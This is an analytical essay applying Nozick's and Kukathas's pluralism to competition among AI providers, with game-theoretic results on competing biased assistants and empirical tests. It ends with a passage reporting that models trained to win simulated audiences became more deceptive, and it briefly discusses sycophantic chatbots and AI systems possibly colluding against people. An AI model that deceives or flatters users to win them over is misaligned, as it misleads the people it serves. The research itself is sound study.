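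*A Critical Commentary on Kukathas's 'Two Constructions of Libertarianism'* (2012) rejects the choice, arguing that protecting liberty doesn't require a legal monopoly because several competing bodies might do it. Kukathas's argument already contains a reply: bodies with different ideas of liberty would enforce different things, and without a final authority some communities would again be free in name only.

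### Does a high cost make a person unfree to leave?

Kukathas's archipelago depends on people being able to leave their communities, and he accepts that leaving can be very hard. A woman from a closed community may find the outside world baffling, and she may lose nearly everything she has by leaving. He says that she may still be free to decide whether to bear that cost: "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom." On his view, a person is unfree to leave only if somebody would stop her.

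Baccarini and Perhat report Kukathas's example of an employer who raises a worker's wage so that she won't leave. The raise makes leaving more expensive, but it would be absurd to say that the employer has wronged her.

Adding numbers shows that the example proves less than Kukathas needs. Suppose the worker earns 100 and could earn 90 elsewhere, so leaving would cost her 10. If her employer raises her pay to 150, leaving would cost her 60. It would also cost her 60 if he instead kept her pay at 100 and persuaded every other firm in town to offer her no more than 40. The raise gives her a better choice, between 150 and 90, while the arrangement with the other firms gives her a worse one, between 100 and 40. The example shows that a high cost of leaving isn't enough to make someone unfree, but it doesn't show that the source of the cost is irrelevant.

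Kukathas could reply that the other firms are also free to associate with whom they like, and so may refuse to hire her. That reply is consistent, but the harmless case of the pay rise doesn't support it. His claim is strongest where a person would have to give up something good. If a large loss were enough to make people unfree, the fisherman, who has friends, family and faith to lose, would be less free than a lonely man with nothing to lose.

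Baccarini and Perhat test the claim with a woman they call Meliha, who lives in a village like Fatima's but hates her life and finds the village's values outrageous. In one version, she doesn't know that there is anywhere else to go. Kukathas's account of cost doesn't fit her, because she can't decide whether leaving is worth it for something she has never heard of. In another version, she knows of better places, but the journey would probably kill her, and her upbringing has left her unable to cope if she survived. They object that every alternative is miserable and that her community's own practices have made it so. Fagan adds that leaving takes resources and outsiders willing to accept the newcomer, and that some women in particular may have neither. This inequality is central to the egalitarian objections of Susan Okin and Brian Barry.

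### How he differs from Nozick

The archipelago looks so much like Nozick's framework that a reviewer in Mises Review was surprised that the 2003 book doesn't discuss the resemblance. But Nozick wants people to find the best life open to them, while Kukathas wants people with incompatible consciences to live in peace. An archipelago of mediocre islands whose inhabitants never thought of moving would disappoint Nozick but could still meet Kukathas's standard. Cheang and Ho (2026) bring the theories closer together in *Beyond Confucian Perfectionism and Democracy*. Their case for competing jurisdictions in East Asia draws on Kukathas, but it rests partly on the claim that competition helps people discover which ways of life suit them, which is much like Nozick's filter.

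Nozick and Kukathas also disagree about the state. Kukathas's doubts about letting it enforce a right of exit rest on a broader objection. In a passage quoted in Natural Rights Libertarian, he writes that "The state will never be merely a framework", because it offers people a way of life of its own. But he is not a consistent anarchist. In his 2003 book he allows for a political authority that upholds a framework of law and is indifferent to how people live, and in his 1998 paper he warns that the collapse of a state is never desirable for those caught up in it. Friedman, who defends Nozick in Natural Rights Libertarian, knows of no territory where an orderly anarchy now protects people's rights.

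Another difference is that each member of a meta-utopia must think her own community the best available, whereas Kukathas requires only that she acquiesce. He can accept the situation of Nozick's underpaid carpenter as it is, so his theory is easier to apply where moving is expensive. But he can't treat people's staying as evidence that a community is any good.

### Who secures the freedom to leave?

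If no authority stands above the communities, it is unclear who would stop one of them from refusing to let its members leave. Kukathas's best answer is that exit mostly requires outsiders to refuse to help a community keep its members. Neighbouring communities would not return runaways, and courts would not recognise a group's claim to its members. His example is non-refoulement, the rule in refugee law against returning people to a country where they would be in danger. Such a rule can work without a world government, but it protects only people who have already left, and they still need somebody to admit them.

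Baccarini and Perhat doubt that the freedom to leave, as Kukathas describes it, is a political right at all. Without schools or other institutions to support it, they say, it resembles the freedom Jean-Paul Sartre finds even in a prisoner, who can choose how to respond to his imprisonment. They also find the theory incoherent. Kukathas lets a community keep its members ignorant and unskilled out of respect for the consciences of those who run it. Baccarini and Perhat ask why conscience can justify this but not holding members by force or stopping a neighbouring community from doing what one's own considers sinful.

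Kukathas can reply that freedom of conscience covers how people live with those who go along with them, but gives them no right to take over anyone else's conscience. A community therefore may not lock its members in or raid its neighbours. It is less clear that it may deliberately keep a child ignorant so that she will never leave, since this also decides for her which conscience she will live by.

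Norton would keep most of the archipelago and add a few guarantees. He agrees that associations may discriminate and restrict speech, but he wants leaving to be a real option, which in a modern Western country requires that everyone get an education and be able to earn a living outside the group. He would also let the state intervene when parents refuse medical care for a child. Kukathas points to the long record of failed state interventions, which Norton accepts as a reason to intervene cautiously but not as a reason to rule intervention out.

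Even these guarantees need an authority that can inspect a community's schools, and Kukathas fears that any such authority will be captured. Baccarini and Perhat accept that this can happen, and name Hungary and Poland as democracies where it was happening when they wrote. They still prefer a constitutional state because its citizens can invoke its own principles against rulers who abuse them. A captive in the Federation of Liberty would have no common principles or court to appeal to against her community.

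## The case for applying these theories to AI providers

Neither Nozick nor Kukathas wrote about AI, and no single work applies their theories in full to AI companies. The closest thing to a statement of market pluralism for today's assistants is *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* (2025) by Eli Lehrer, president of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank. Lehrer argues that the law should police what AI systems do and let their moral outlooks differ. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that real goods such as justice and mercy conflict and that no calculation can reconcile them. Connecting Lehrer's position to Nozick's framework and Kukathas's archipelago means extending both theories to AI.

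### Matching the parts

An AI provider corresponds to Nozick's association, and a user to its member. The model's values correspond to the community's rules. Just as a kibbutz requires its members to share equally, a provider trains its assistant to refuse some requests, argue for some answers and stay neutral on others. The law that binds all providers corresponds to Nozick's framework.

Nozick's test of stability also applies to AI providers, including the condition that people must believe a rival would last. A start-up with an ideal assistant is a poor alternative for someone who expects it to go bankrupt within a year. The market would be a meta-utopia if every user thought her own assistant the best available.

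Kukathas would require only that users acquiesce in an assistant's values. Someone who dislikes her assistant's answers about euthanasia, but keeps it because it is good with spreadsheets, meets that standard. His principles also protect providers. The law could not force a Catholic publisher to offer an assistant that defends abortion, but the publisher would have to leave its customers free to use a rival's.

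It is harder to say what the common law should contain. Lehrer would keep the existing rules on discrimination, consumer protection and negligence, which apply whether an institution acts through people or machines, and add narrow rules for specific new harms. He would also limit variety in some fields, because he thinks an AI system that performs surgery or designs bridges on its own should have to be certified and follow the profession's ethical code.

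*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) calls for AI agents that users control and that act for users rather than for large platforms. This would require public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, open standards for safety and for making systems work together, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Nozick's minimal state would punish fraud and enforce contracts, but it could not tax people to pay for the computing power. A market pluralist therefore has to decide whether the law should only permit new providers or also help create them.

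### Disagreement that argument doesn't end

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would converge on a single ethics. If the axiom were true, variety among AI systems would be a temporary measure until somebody found the right values. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, think that much work on AI alignment depends on the axiom without stating it. They doubt it because many disagreements seem to survive education, information and time to think. For example, people differ over whether fairness means equal shares, help for those in need, reward for effort or respect for rank. An assistant that helps a family divide an inheritance has to use some idea of fairness, and a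 different family might find that idea unjust.

Leibo and colleagues go further than market pluralism needs to. They hold that standards of evidence vary between cultures as much as manners do, so they don't assume that people will converge even on questions most would call factual. But an assistant that gives the wrong dose of morphine has made a mistake whatever community it serves. A market pluralist can accept that some answers are false and still hold that nobody has authority to settle moral questions for everyone.

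They also argue against a single assistant on practical grounds. An assistant that works in every setting, and can't tell which one it is in, has to behave acceptably in the strictest one. A comedy writer may want a mildly offensive joke, but the same joke would be out of place in a company's technical support. So the designers make the assistant bland everywhere. This is a good reason to have different assistants, but a weaker one to have different providers, because one company could offer both kinds of assistant if it knew who was asking.

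### When one authority is wrong

The stronger argument against imposing one answer is that whoever chooses it may choose badly. Persistent disagreement doesn't show that imposing an answer is wrong, since one side may be right. Lehrer warns that if all AI systems share the same assumptions, one design flaw could spread through billions of them. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), whose affiliations include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, write in *Positive Alignment* that a handful of scientists largely decide the values of the leading models. They use the term "values chokepoint" for an arrangement in which one institution fixes a model's values before anybody else can adapt it. Kukathas's fear of capture applies here too, because a body with the power to set every assistant's values would be well worth capturing.

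Variety among providers can make it less likely that everyone is misled at once. Suppose anyone who sets an assistant's values has a 10 percent chance of getting some important question badly wrong. A single authority then has a 10 percent chance of misleading everybody. If three providers each serve a third of the public and err independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. On average, 10 percent of the public is still misled. But in 999 cases out of a thousand, at least one provider gets the question right, so people can compare answers and switch providers.

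Variety increases the risk when one bad system is enough to cause a disaster. With the same numbers, the chance that at least one of the three providers makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The other two providers limit the damage if the mistake is poor advice about a funeral, but if it is helping somebody make a nerve agent, three providers are more dangerous than one. Market pluralism therefore needs common rules against serious harm, even though these rules carry the risk of central error that pluralism is meant to avoid elsewhere. Laukkonen and colleagues make a similar distinction, accepting that some central direction is arguably compatible with preventing harm, but they think that any central attempt to define a good life ends in paternalism or worse.

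The argument also depends on the providers' mistakes being independent. Companies that train on the same text, give their raters similar instructions and copy one another will tend to make the same mistakes, so having three of them may be little safer than having one.

Lehrer extends the argument to superintelligence, AI that is more capable than any person in every field. He expects many such systems with different moral educations to debate and restrain one another, much as courts restrain the police. This extension is much more speculative. Courts and police answer to a constitution that both usually obey, and AI systems that disagree about ethics could instead fight one another or cooperate against people.

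### Learning by trial

Nozick's argument for trying out many communities, rather than designing one, also supports variety among providers. Lehrer makes a similar claim about machines, using the political anthropologist James C. Scott's term *metis*, meaning practical judgement gained from experience. Lehrer's example of a system without it is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021 after training it on millions of moral judgements from the public. Delphi answered that it was wrong to lie to protect a friend, but gave the opposite answer when asked about a woman lying to protect a friend. Faults like this are easier to find by using a system than by reading its principles.

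Two religious assistants that Lehrer describes show the kind of experiment a market allows. Magisterium AI answers from Catholic teaching and declines to speculate, even on questions that divide the Church. Rebbe.io, which draws on rabbinic sources, can discuss Jewish dietary law in detail but won't recommend a kosher restaurant, because that would blur the line between a legal judgement and a preference. A central authority would have little reason to think of Rebbe.io's rule and no good reason to impose it on everyone. Other providers can copy the rule if Rebbe.io's users find it useful, and few people are affected if they don't.

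Users learn less from trying out assistants when they can't recognise a fault. A user soon notices if an assistant refuses too much, but she may never notice if it flatters her, because she doesn't see the franker answer another system would have given.

### A town of 100 people

An invented example illustrates the benefit to people who disagree with the majority. In a town of 100 adults where assisted dying is legal, people often ask an AI assistant what can be done for a relative who is dying in pain. Sixty want it to explain every lawful option, including assisted dying, without recommending any. Thirty believe that deliberately ending a life is always wrong, and want an assistant that helps with pain relief and comfort and doesn't present death as a treatment. The other ten want frank advice, including a recommendation of assisted dying if the assistant judges that kindest.

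If the town council requires every assistant to give the majority's answer, 60 people get the assistant they want and 40 don't. If three providers each serve one group, all 100 get the one they want. Under the law, the dissenters have to win the next vote, which the smallest group, with ten people, is very unlikely to do, while in the market they only have to find one provider willing to serve them.

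The council could do better by choosing a compromise, such as an assistant that explains assisted dying only to people who ask. If all of the 60, 20 of the 30 and 5 of the 10 could accept this, 85 people would have an acceptable assistant. The market's advantage therefore depends on how many people cannot accept the best available compromise. The Dartmouth and Stanford finding that Americans prefer neutral answers suggests that there may be few such people on some questions.

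The example also assumes that somebody will serve each group. Suppose each user pays $50 a year, and adapting and running a separate assistant costs $1,000. The 60 bring in $3,000 and the 30 bring in $1,500, but the ten bring in only $500, so nobody serves them. The market then satisfies 90 people, not many more than the compromise does. To cover the cost of serving the ten, a provider would have to find ten more customers like them elsewhere. Some users may also do well by combining several assistants that don't suit them individually, and economists have studied this possibility formally.

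In the real market, many people seem to be in the position of the ten. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 American adults and 23 leading models the same ten dilemmas. Each dilemma set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. In one, a user with few savings wants an immediate resignation letter after a bad day. The assistant can write it, which counts as respecting autonomy, or first go through the user's finances and alternatives, which counts as helpfulness. About 37 percent of the participants put autonomy or helpfulness first overall, but none of the models did. Seven models put equity first, compared with under 8 percent of the participants.

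The 37 percent figure depends on the choice of five values and on labels that people could dispute, since a user who only wants her letter might not call a talk about savings helpful. The test also covered only the models' default behaviour, which users can often change with instructions. Even so, it shows that 23 models can leave large groups without a close match. By the researchers' measure, the average mismatch would be 47 percent lower if users chose between two imaginary models, one concerned only with honesty and the other only with autonomy, than if they chose among all 23 real ones. This illustrates that the spread of values on offer can matter more than the number of providers, although nobody would want an assistant that cared only about honesty, and the figure rests on a simple formula for how much users benefit.

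The town example makes three more assumptions:

- **People know which assistant suits them and can switch freely.** Otherwise some of the 100 will stay with the wrong one.
- **Each person cares only about her own assistant.** If the 30 also mind that their neighbours' assistants mention assisted dying, three providers won't satisfy them. These are the wishes that Bader's test sets aside.
- **An assistant's answer affects only the person who asks.** Here the person asking is a relative. A daughter who belongs to the 60 may be asking about a mother who belongs to the 30.

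The three providers also can't settle whether assisted dying should be legal, since it can't be legal for the 60 and illegal for the 30 in the same hospital. Lehrer answers that the law sometimes has to choose between moral claims, but people who lose remain free to say the law is wrong. On his view, their assistants should be free to say so too.

A single provider with three settings would also satisfy all 100 people, but it could remove the setting that the ten prefer, and they would have no other provider to switch to.

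### Plural visions of future societies

Much of the writing that connects AI with Nozick's ideas is about how people might live in the distant future, and little of it covers whom they should buy an AI assistant from now. One popular model for this writing, *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) by the blogger Scott Alexander, isn't about AI. Alexander imagines groups of like-minded people settling islands under a central government called UniGov. UniGov prevents wars, stops pollution that crosses borders, and keeps communities from broadcasting unwanted media at one another. It also provides free transport to anyone who wants to leave and requires every child to take a class about the other islands. Alexander compares his archipelago to Nozick's utopia, but Kukathas distrusts central authorities that correct communities, as UniGov does.

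Alexander also doubts that the right to leave matters much in practice. Americans can choose among fifty states with quite different policies, yet few move for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs, friends and families where they are. He sees more promise in online groups, whose members can share norms without moving house. An AI provider is more like these groups than like an island.

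In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) takes Nozick's thought experiment almost literally. He says that to align a powerful AI system with humanity, designers would have to learn what each person values, combine those values, and build a system that acts on the result. He thinks combining them is probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, so he proposes to skip that step and give each person a simulated universe that adapts to her wishes. If the AI system running one universe fails, the damage stays inside that universe.

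The other inhabitants of such a universe could be characters without consciousness. Nozick's would-be king loses his subjects to better worlds, but under Yampolskiy's proposal he could keep his kingdom because there would be nobody in it to exploit. Yampolskiy claims that the arrangement is better for everyone except people who want others to have less of what they value, an exception that covers much the same wishes as Bader's test excludes. The arrangement still needs a framework to divide resources among the universes and protect the real world that runs them. Yampolskiy leaves the security of that system for future work.

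The philosopher William MacAskill is more cautious about specifying an ideal society. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. It would keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values. But MacAskill warns against accepting whatever emerges from markets and competition between states, because he sees little reason to expect the result to be close to the best. So a supporter of viatopia may well reject market pluralism.

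*The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) treats viatopia as a development of Nozick's idea. Drawing on a literature review, Ramsahoye says that meta-utopia has "arguably" come closest to a consensus about the future among people working on progress studies, AI alignment, rationalism and effective altruism. These communities are small and overlap, and the agreement is about what society should look like after very advanced AI arrives. Someone could share that view and still want a single, strictly regulated AI provider today.

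Ramsahoye's article also describes a problem that does apply to current products. A culture can protect itself from stronger ones by closing its borders and filtering what its members see, but these barriers can also trap them and keep them from learning about alternatives. An assistant that a strict community builds for its children could protect its way of life but leave the children knowing as little about other lives as Kukathas's Fatima.

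### Proposals for today's products

Proposals for existing systems mostly combine choice with other ways of sharing power. Leibo and colleagues want assistants to have more information about their setting and to keep adapting to feedback. They also want communities to shape the norms of the systems they use, with authority divided among users, developers, platforms and regulators. One company could supply a general model and maintain its basic safety guardrails, while others adapted it to their own purposes.

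Laukkonen and colleagues would create a separate market for that adaptation. A parent might buy a set of values for home schooling from an educational charity and apply it to a general model. Groups could copy a set of values, change it and leave with their own version, so that no group's values had to prevail over the rest. Sellers wouldn't have to train a model from scratch, so many more could enter the market. The proposal also includes citizens' assemblies and councils that set the rules for particular online communities, so it relies on voice as well as exit.

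In both proposals, the company that supplies the general model competes for users and also sets limits that bind the other sellers, so a private competitor controls part of the framework. Lehrer's remedy is a strong supply of open-source models, which anyone can adapt without a company's permission.

### How providers differ from communities

The theories suit AI providers better than they suit the communities Nozick and Kukathas had in mind, in two ways that follow from a provider having no territory. First, a provider can draw users from anywhere in the world, so Nozick's utopian who needs two hundred like-minded people and finds only twelve can look for the rest elsewhere. Second, people can use a new assistant without leaving their homes or persuading their neighbours to join them.

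People can also use several providers at once, whereas hardly anyone can live in both a monastery and a commune. A Catholic programmer can ask Magisterium AI about doctrine and another assistant about her code. She can try a new system for an afternoon before giving up the old one, or keep a provider but go elsewhere for the questions on which she distrusts it. Switching providers also need not involve many of the losses that make it so hard to leave a closed community, such as losing one's family.

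The comparison is weaker in other respects. Members of Nozick's communities can agree to make them whatever they like, but users don't usually write a provider's rules. Users are more like a shop's customers than members of a kibbutz. This also weakens Kukathas's argument from conscience. Someone who believes in common property needs other people to share with, but she can follow an assistant's advice whether or not anyone else uses it. His argument fits a church whose members build an assistant together better than it fits the millions of strangers who subscribe to ChatGPT.

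An assistant's actions also affect people who never chose it, as with the dying mother in the town. Communities affect outsiders too. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and environmental groups that lobby for laws binding everyone. But an assistant that screens job applicants or advises a hospital affects outsiders as part of its ordinary work, and they can't protect themselves by choosing another provider.

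Finally, founding a leading provider is very expensive. A few families with some land can start a commune, but training a model that competes with the best takes enormous computing power and scarce expertise. Adapting an existing model is far cheaper, so most providers with unusual values will probably start that way. A church that rents its model from a large company can decide what its assistant says about euthanasia, but the company can still raise the price, change the model or withdraw it.

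## When competition serves users whom no single provider serves

In the town of 100 people, each group looked for a provider that shared its values, and the smallest group couldn't pay for one. But a user may not need a provider that shares her values. If two companies want to mislead her in opposite directions, each may have to tell her the truth to avoid losing her to the other. Collina, Goel and colleagues prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026, first released in 2025) that this happens under certain conditions.

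They use game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. The providers move first. Each commits to a rule for how its model converses, in practice a trained model with its safety filters and refusal policy. The user learns how the models behave, then decides which to consult and what to ask. When a particular case comes up, the models have information about it that she lacks, so she talks to them before acting.

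In this game, everyone's payoff depends on what the user does and on the facts of the case. The providers want to influence her decision. A drug company, for example, wants doctors to prescribe its drug, whichever assistant they consult.

The researchers look for equilibria, situations where no provider could do better by changing its own model while the others keep theirs. They then compare the user's result with what she would get from a perfectly aligned assistant, one whose goals exactly match hers.

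### Biases that cancel

The main condition in the paper is market alignment: some weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own. As a formula, for every action *a* and every set of facts *y*,

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

Here *u* is how good the action is for the user, and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are how good it is for each of the *k* providers. The weights *w* add up to one. The constant *c* raises or lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change which action scores best. The number *ε* is the largest gap between the mix and the user's aims. No weight may be negative, so a provider that wants the exact opposite of what the user wants doesn't help her.

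In the paper's example, a doctor uses AI assistants that prefer good treatments but each favour one drug maker's products. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the patients need drug A and half need drug B, and the doctor can't tell which are which. The right drug gives a patient 6 points of benefit and the wrong one gives 3. Each drug's maker offers an assistant that can tell the patients apart. Each maker cares about the patient as much as the doctor does, but also values each prescription of its drug at 4 points.

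| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's score | Maker of A | Maker of B | Makers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| A | B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| B | A | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| B | B | 6 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

The maker of A would rather sell A even to a patient who needs B, since it scores 7 if that patient gets A and 6 otherwise. The maker of B has the opposite bias. But the average of the two makers' scores is always the doctor's score plus 2, so the condition holds exactly (*ε* = 0) with weights of one half each and *c* = −2.

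If the maker of A had the only assistant, the assistant would recommend A to everyone. A's maker would then get 8.5 points on average, against 8 for honest advice, while the doctor would get 4.5 instead of 6. Now the maker of B enters the market. It gets only 4.5 as long as the doctor prescribes A to everyone. If its assistant gives honest advice, the doctor will switch to it, and B's maker will get 8. B's maker could try to do slightly better by making its assistant only a little more honest than its rival's, but then A's maker could win the doctor back in the same way, and so on until the advice is fully honest.

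The general proof uses the same idea. The makers' average is the doctor's score plus 2, so whenever she scores lower than she would with honest advice, their average is lower too. At least one maker would then gain by switching to honest advice, so the situation can't be an equilibrium.

Different biases don't help in the same way if the providers ignore each other. In another of the paper's examples, a judge must convict or acquit defendants, two-thirds of whom are guilty. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise her, and their aims add up exactly to hers, but each plans as if nobody else were advising her. The prosecutor tells her nothing, because she would convict everyone on the odds alone. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too, which is as far as he can go before she stops believing him. The judge takes both advisers into account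 and still acquits half of the guilty defendants.

### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three results under market alignment. The first covers a user who consults all the models and reasons perfectly. If a perfectly aligned assistant could lead her to the best decision, in every equilibrium she does at most 2*ε* worse than she would with that assistant. For instance, if the drug makers' biases cancelled only to within 0.25 points, the doctor would still average at least 5.5 out of 6.

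The second result allows for a less capable user. She tells each model honestly what she currently thinks of each option, and she usually picks a good option but sometimes a worse one. An aligned assistant would only need to be able to teach her roughly how good each option is. She may lose a little more than 2*ε* because her estimates contain errors and she sometimes chooses poorly. This result also assumes that her knowledge and the models' knowledge overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful.

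In the third result, the user tries all the models, picks the one that serves her best on average and uses only that one. A hospital that tests several assistants before signing a contract is in roughly this position, and so is the doctor in the example. The user again gets at least what an aligned assistant would give her, minus 2*ε*. This result requires no assumption about how much an aligned assistant could teach her.

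Nozick's framework lets people look for a community that suits them, whereas under these guarantees the doctor gets honest advice even though both companies would prefer to deceive her.

### One model for each user, or one for all

The doctor is one user with one set of aims, but market pluralism is about people who want different things. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the game to many users and compare two kinds of market. In a personalised market, a provider can vary its model's behaviour from user to user, as it can with assistants that have memories and user profiles. In an anonymous market, it has to offer everyone the same model, as happens when anyone can download it.

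Weak market alignment, the condition for many users, requires that each provider's aims divide into separate pieces, one for each user's decision. It also requires that, for each user, some weighted mix of the providers' pieces for her decision come close to her own aims.

Under this condition, when models are personalised, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the providers know. If one user were doing badly, some provider could gain by offering her a better model without changing anything for its other users.

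A provider that gives everyone the same model can't help one user without helping the rest, and this can lead to a bad result for all of them. Suppose Anna and Ben can each pick one of 100 options or do nothing, and the same option is right for both. Picking the right option is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and doing nothing 0.05. A blind guess is worth 0.01 on average, so without help both do nothing.

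Two providers know the right option. The first gets 0.25 if Anna picks it and 0.75 if Ben does nothing. The second gets 0.25 if Ben picks it and 0.75 if Anna does nothing. If neither provider's model reveals the right option, each provider gets 0.75. If one of them releases a model that does reveal it, Anna and Ben will both use that model, and that provider's payoff will drop to 0.25. So neither provider releases such a model, and Anna and Ben get 0.05 each when they could have had 1.

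If the models are personalised, the first provider can tell Anna alone, which raises its payoff from 0.75 to 1. The second provider has the same reason to tell Ben. Both users then get 1, and each provider gets 0.25. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older finding in economics that firms able to charge each customer a different price may compete so hard for each one that prices fall to cost.

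An anonymous market also has a good equilibrium, in which both providers reveal the answer. Neither can keep anyone ignorant by stopping, because the other still reveals it. Weak market alignment doesn't determine which equilibrium the market will reach.

One model for all reliably serves everyone under the stronger condition that each provider's aims are a weighted mix of the users' aims and each user's aims get some weight from at least one provider. A provider that can share everything it knows will then want to share it. Even so, a new user can undo this result. In one of the paper's examples, a user's payoff falls from 1 to two-thirds when a second user arrives whom the only provider would like to keep ignorant. In a personalised market, existing users keep their guarantees whoever arrives.

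This complicates Lehrer's case for open-source models, because a model that anyone can download is anonymous in this sense. Open models free users from depending on one company, but they don't by themselves create the user-by-user competition that the stronger guarantee requires. Smaller companies could restore some of that competition by adapting an open model to each customer.

### Testing the condition

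Whether real providers meet the condition is an empirical question. The researchers tested the related question of whether a weighted mix of several models' judgements comes closer to a person's judgements than those of the best single model. They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

One test in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS collection. A small OpenAI model stood in for the user, with instructions to rate each action as an ordinary person with common sense would. The researchers had a larger model reword these instructions in 100 ways and treated the 100 resulting raters as imperfect providers. The best mix of raters had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single rater.

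A similar test compared 100 raters with real people's average film ratings from the MovieLens database. The best weighted mix of raters cut the error by about 71 percent when the weights had to add up to one, and by 75 percent when they didn't. A plain average of all the raters did worse than the best single rater. Both tests gave similar results when the raters started from six different outlooks, such as a utilitarian's and a lawyer's, or a comedy fan's and a thriller fan's.

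These raters were versions of one model with different instructions, and none had anything to sell. The tests therefore show that errors of interpretation can cancel each other out, but they are weak evidence that commercial biases do.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions in Pew Research surveys of Americans, and recorded how nine language models from different companies answered them. Collina and colleagues randomly chose 50 respondents from each of four surveys. The best mix of models consistently came closer to a respondent's answers than the best single model did, and the fit generally improved as they added models.

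The paper on personalisation treated demographic groups as the users, drawing on a 2017 survey on gender and health and a 2021 survey on the economy and democracy. Mixes of models again beat single models, but the hardest groups to match had errors 5 to 20 percent above the average for their category. The hardest political group was always the very conservative. The hardest religious group was Protestants in the 2017 survey and agnostics in the 2021 one, and the hardest income group in 2021 was people with incomes of $100,000 or more. The mixes for Mormon and Jewish respondents relied heavily on particular models, so these groups would have more to lose if one of those models disappeared.

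The stronger condition, which anonymous models need, was harder to meet. Its error was 30 to 40 percent larger, and many single models gave almost no weight to at least one group. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced that problem.

The OpinionQA results also have limits. All nine models date from 2023 or earlier and come from two companies, OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine represented people over 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly. The tests also measure average error, while the theorems depend on the largest error in any single case. Most importantly, a model's survey answers don't establish its provider's aims, since a drug maker's assistant could answer every Pew question like a typical American and still push the company's drug.

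The researchers also calculated equilibria for simulated markets with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider already made a significant difference.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The guarantees assume that users can judge models before choosing. In the doctor's case, they assume that she knows how honest each assistant is and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. A hospital might come close to this by comparing an assistant's past recommendations with what happened to the patients, but someone who asks whether to forgive her brother has no such record to check.

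Even users who notice a fault may not act on it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports on focus groups about using chatbots for emotional support, in which people who recognised that a chatbot was flattering them still felt drawn to it. A flattering chatbot isn't always harmful, though. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to one still made people's decisions less polarised on average. But if users prefer flattery to better advice, being able to personalise a model may help the provider flatter each of them more effectively.

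Collina and colleagues also fix each user's aims in advance, so the models in their game only supply facts the user lacks. An assistant that gradually changed what she wants could leave her satisfied even if it served her original aims badly. Nozick ruled out such changes in his thought experiment too.

The researchers also assume that providers keep to what they offered, on the grounds that training a model is slow and expensive, so its weights stay fixed for a while after release. But a provider can rewrite a system prompt in minutes or replace the model altogether, a power that is central to the republican objection. It can also leave its models unchanged and send a user's questions to a different one. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) shows that a provider may choose the cheaper model when the user would prefer the one more likely to succeed. A doctor could therefore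 test a company's best model and later get answers from a worse one.

Finally, the providers' biases have to differ, because competition does nothing to remove a harmful bias that every provider shares. Suppose that a few of the doctor's patients would gain 6 points from exercise and 5 from either drug, that she can't pick them out, and that the two companies now both sell both drugs, so each adds 2 points for any prescription. For these patients, both companies score either drug at 7 and exercise at 6. No weighted mix of their aims puts exercise first, and neither company gains by recommending it.

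Biases can also differ by accident, if every provider aims at what the user wants but errs in a different direction. These errors tend to cancel, but this may take many providers. With ten possible actions and ten possible situations, the paper's formula shows that 415 independent providers are enough to be 95 percent sure that their plain average is within 0.1 of the user's aims, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is cautious, and a well-chosen mix could need fewer. But there are only a handful of leading AI companies, and they may well make similar mistakes.

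### Models that learn to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence against relying on users' judgement. El and Zou trained models to win over audiences and found that most became more deceptive. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each with 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source material.

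For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. An OpenAI model played these people using short biographies, some of which described film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another OpenAI model checked the results for misleading or harmful content.

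The table gives results for the second version. A win rate of 50 percent would mean that the audience liked the trained model no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Problem measured | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
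| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

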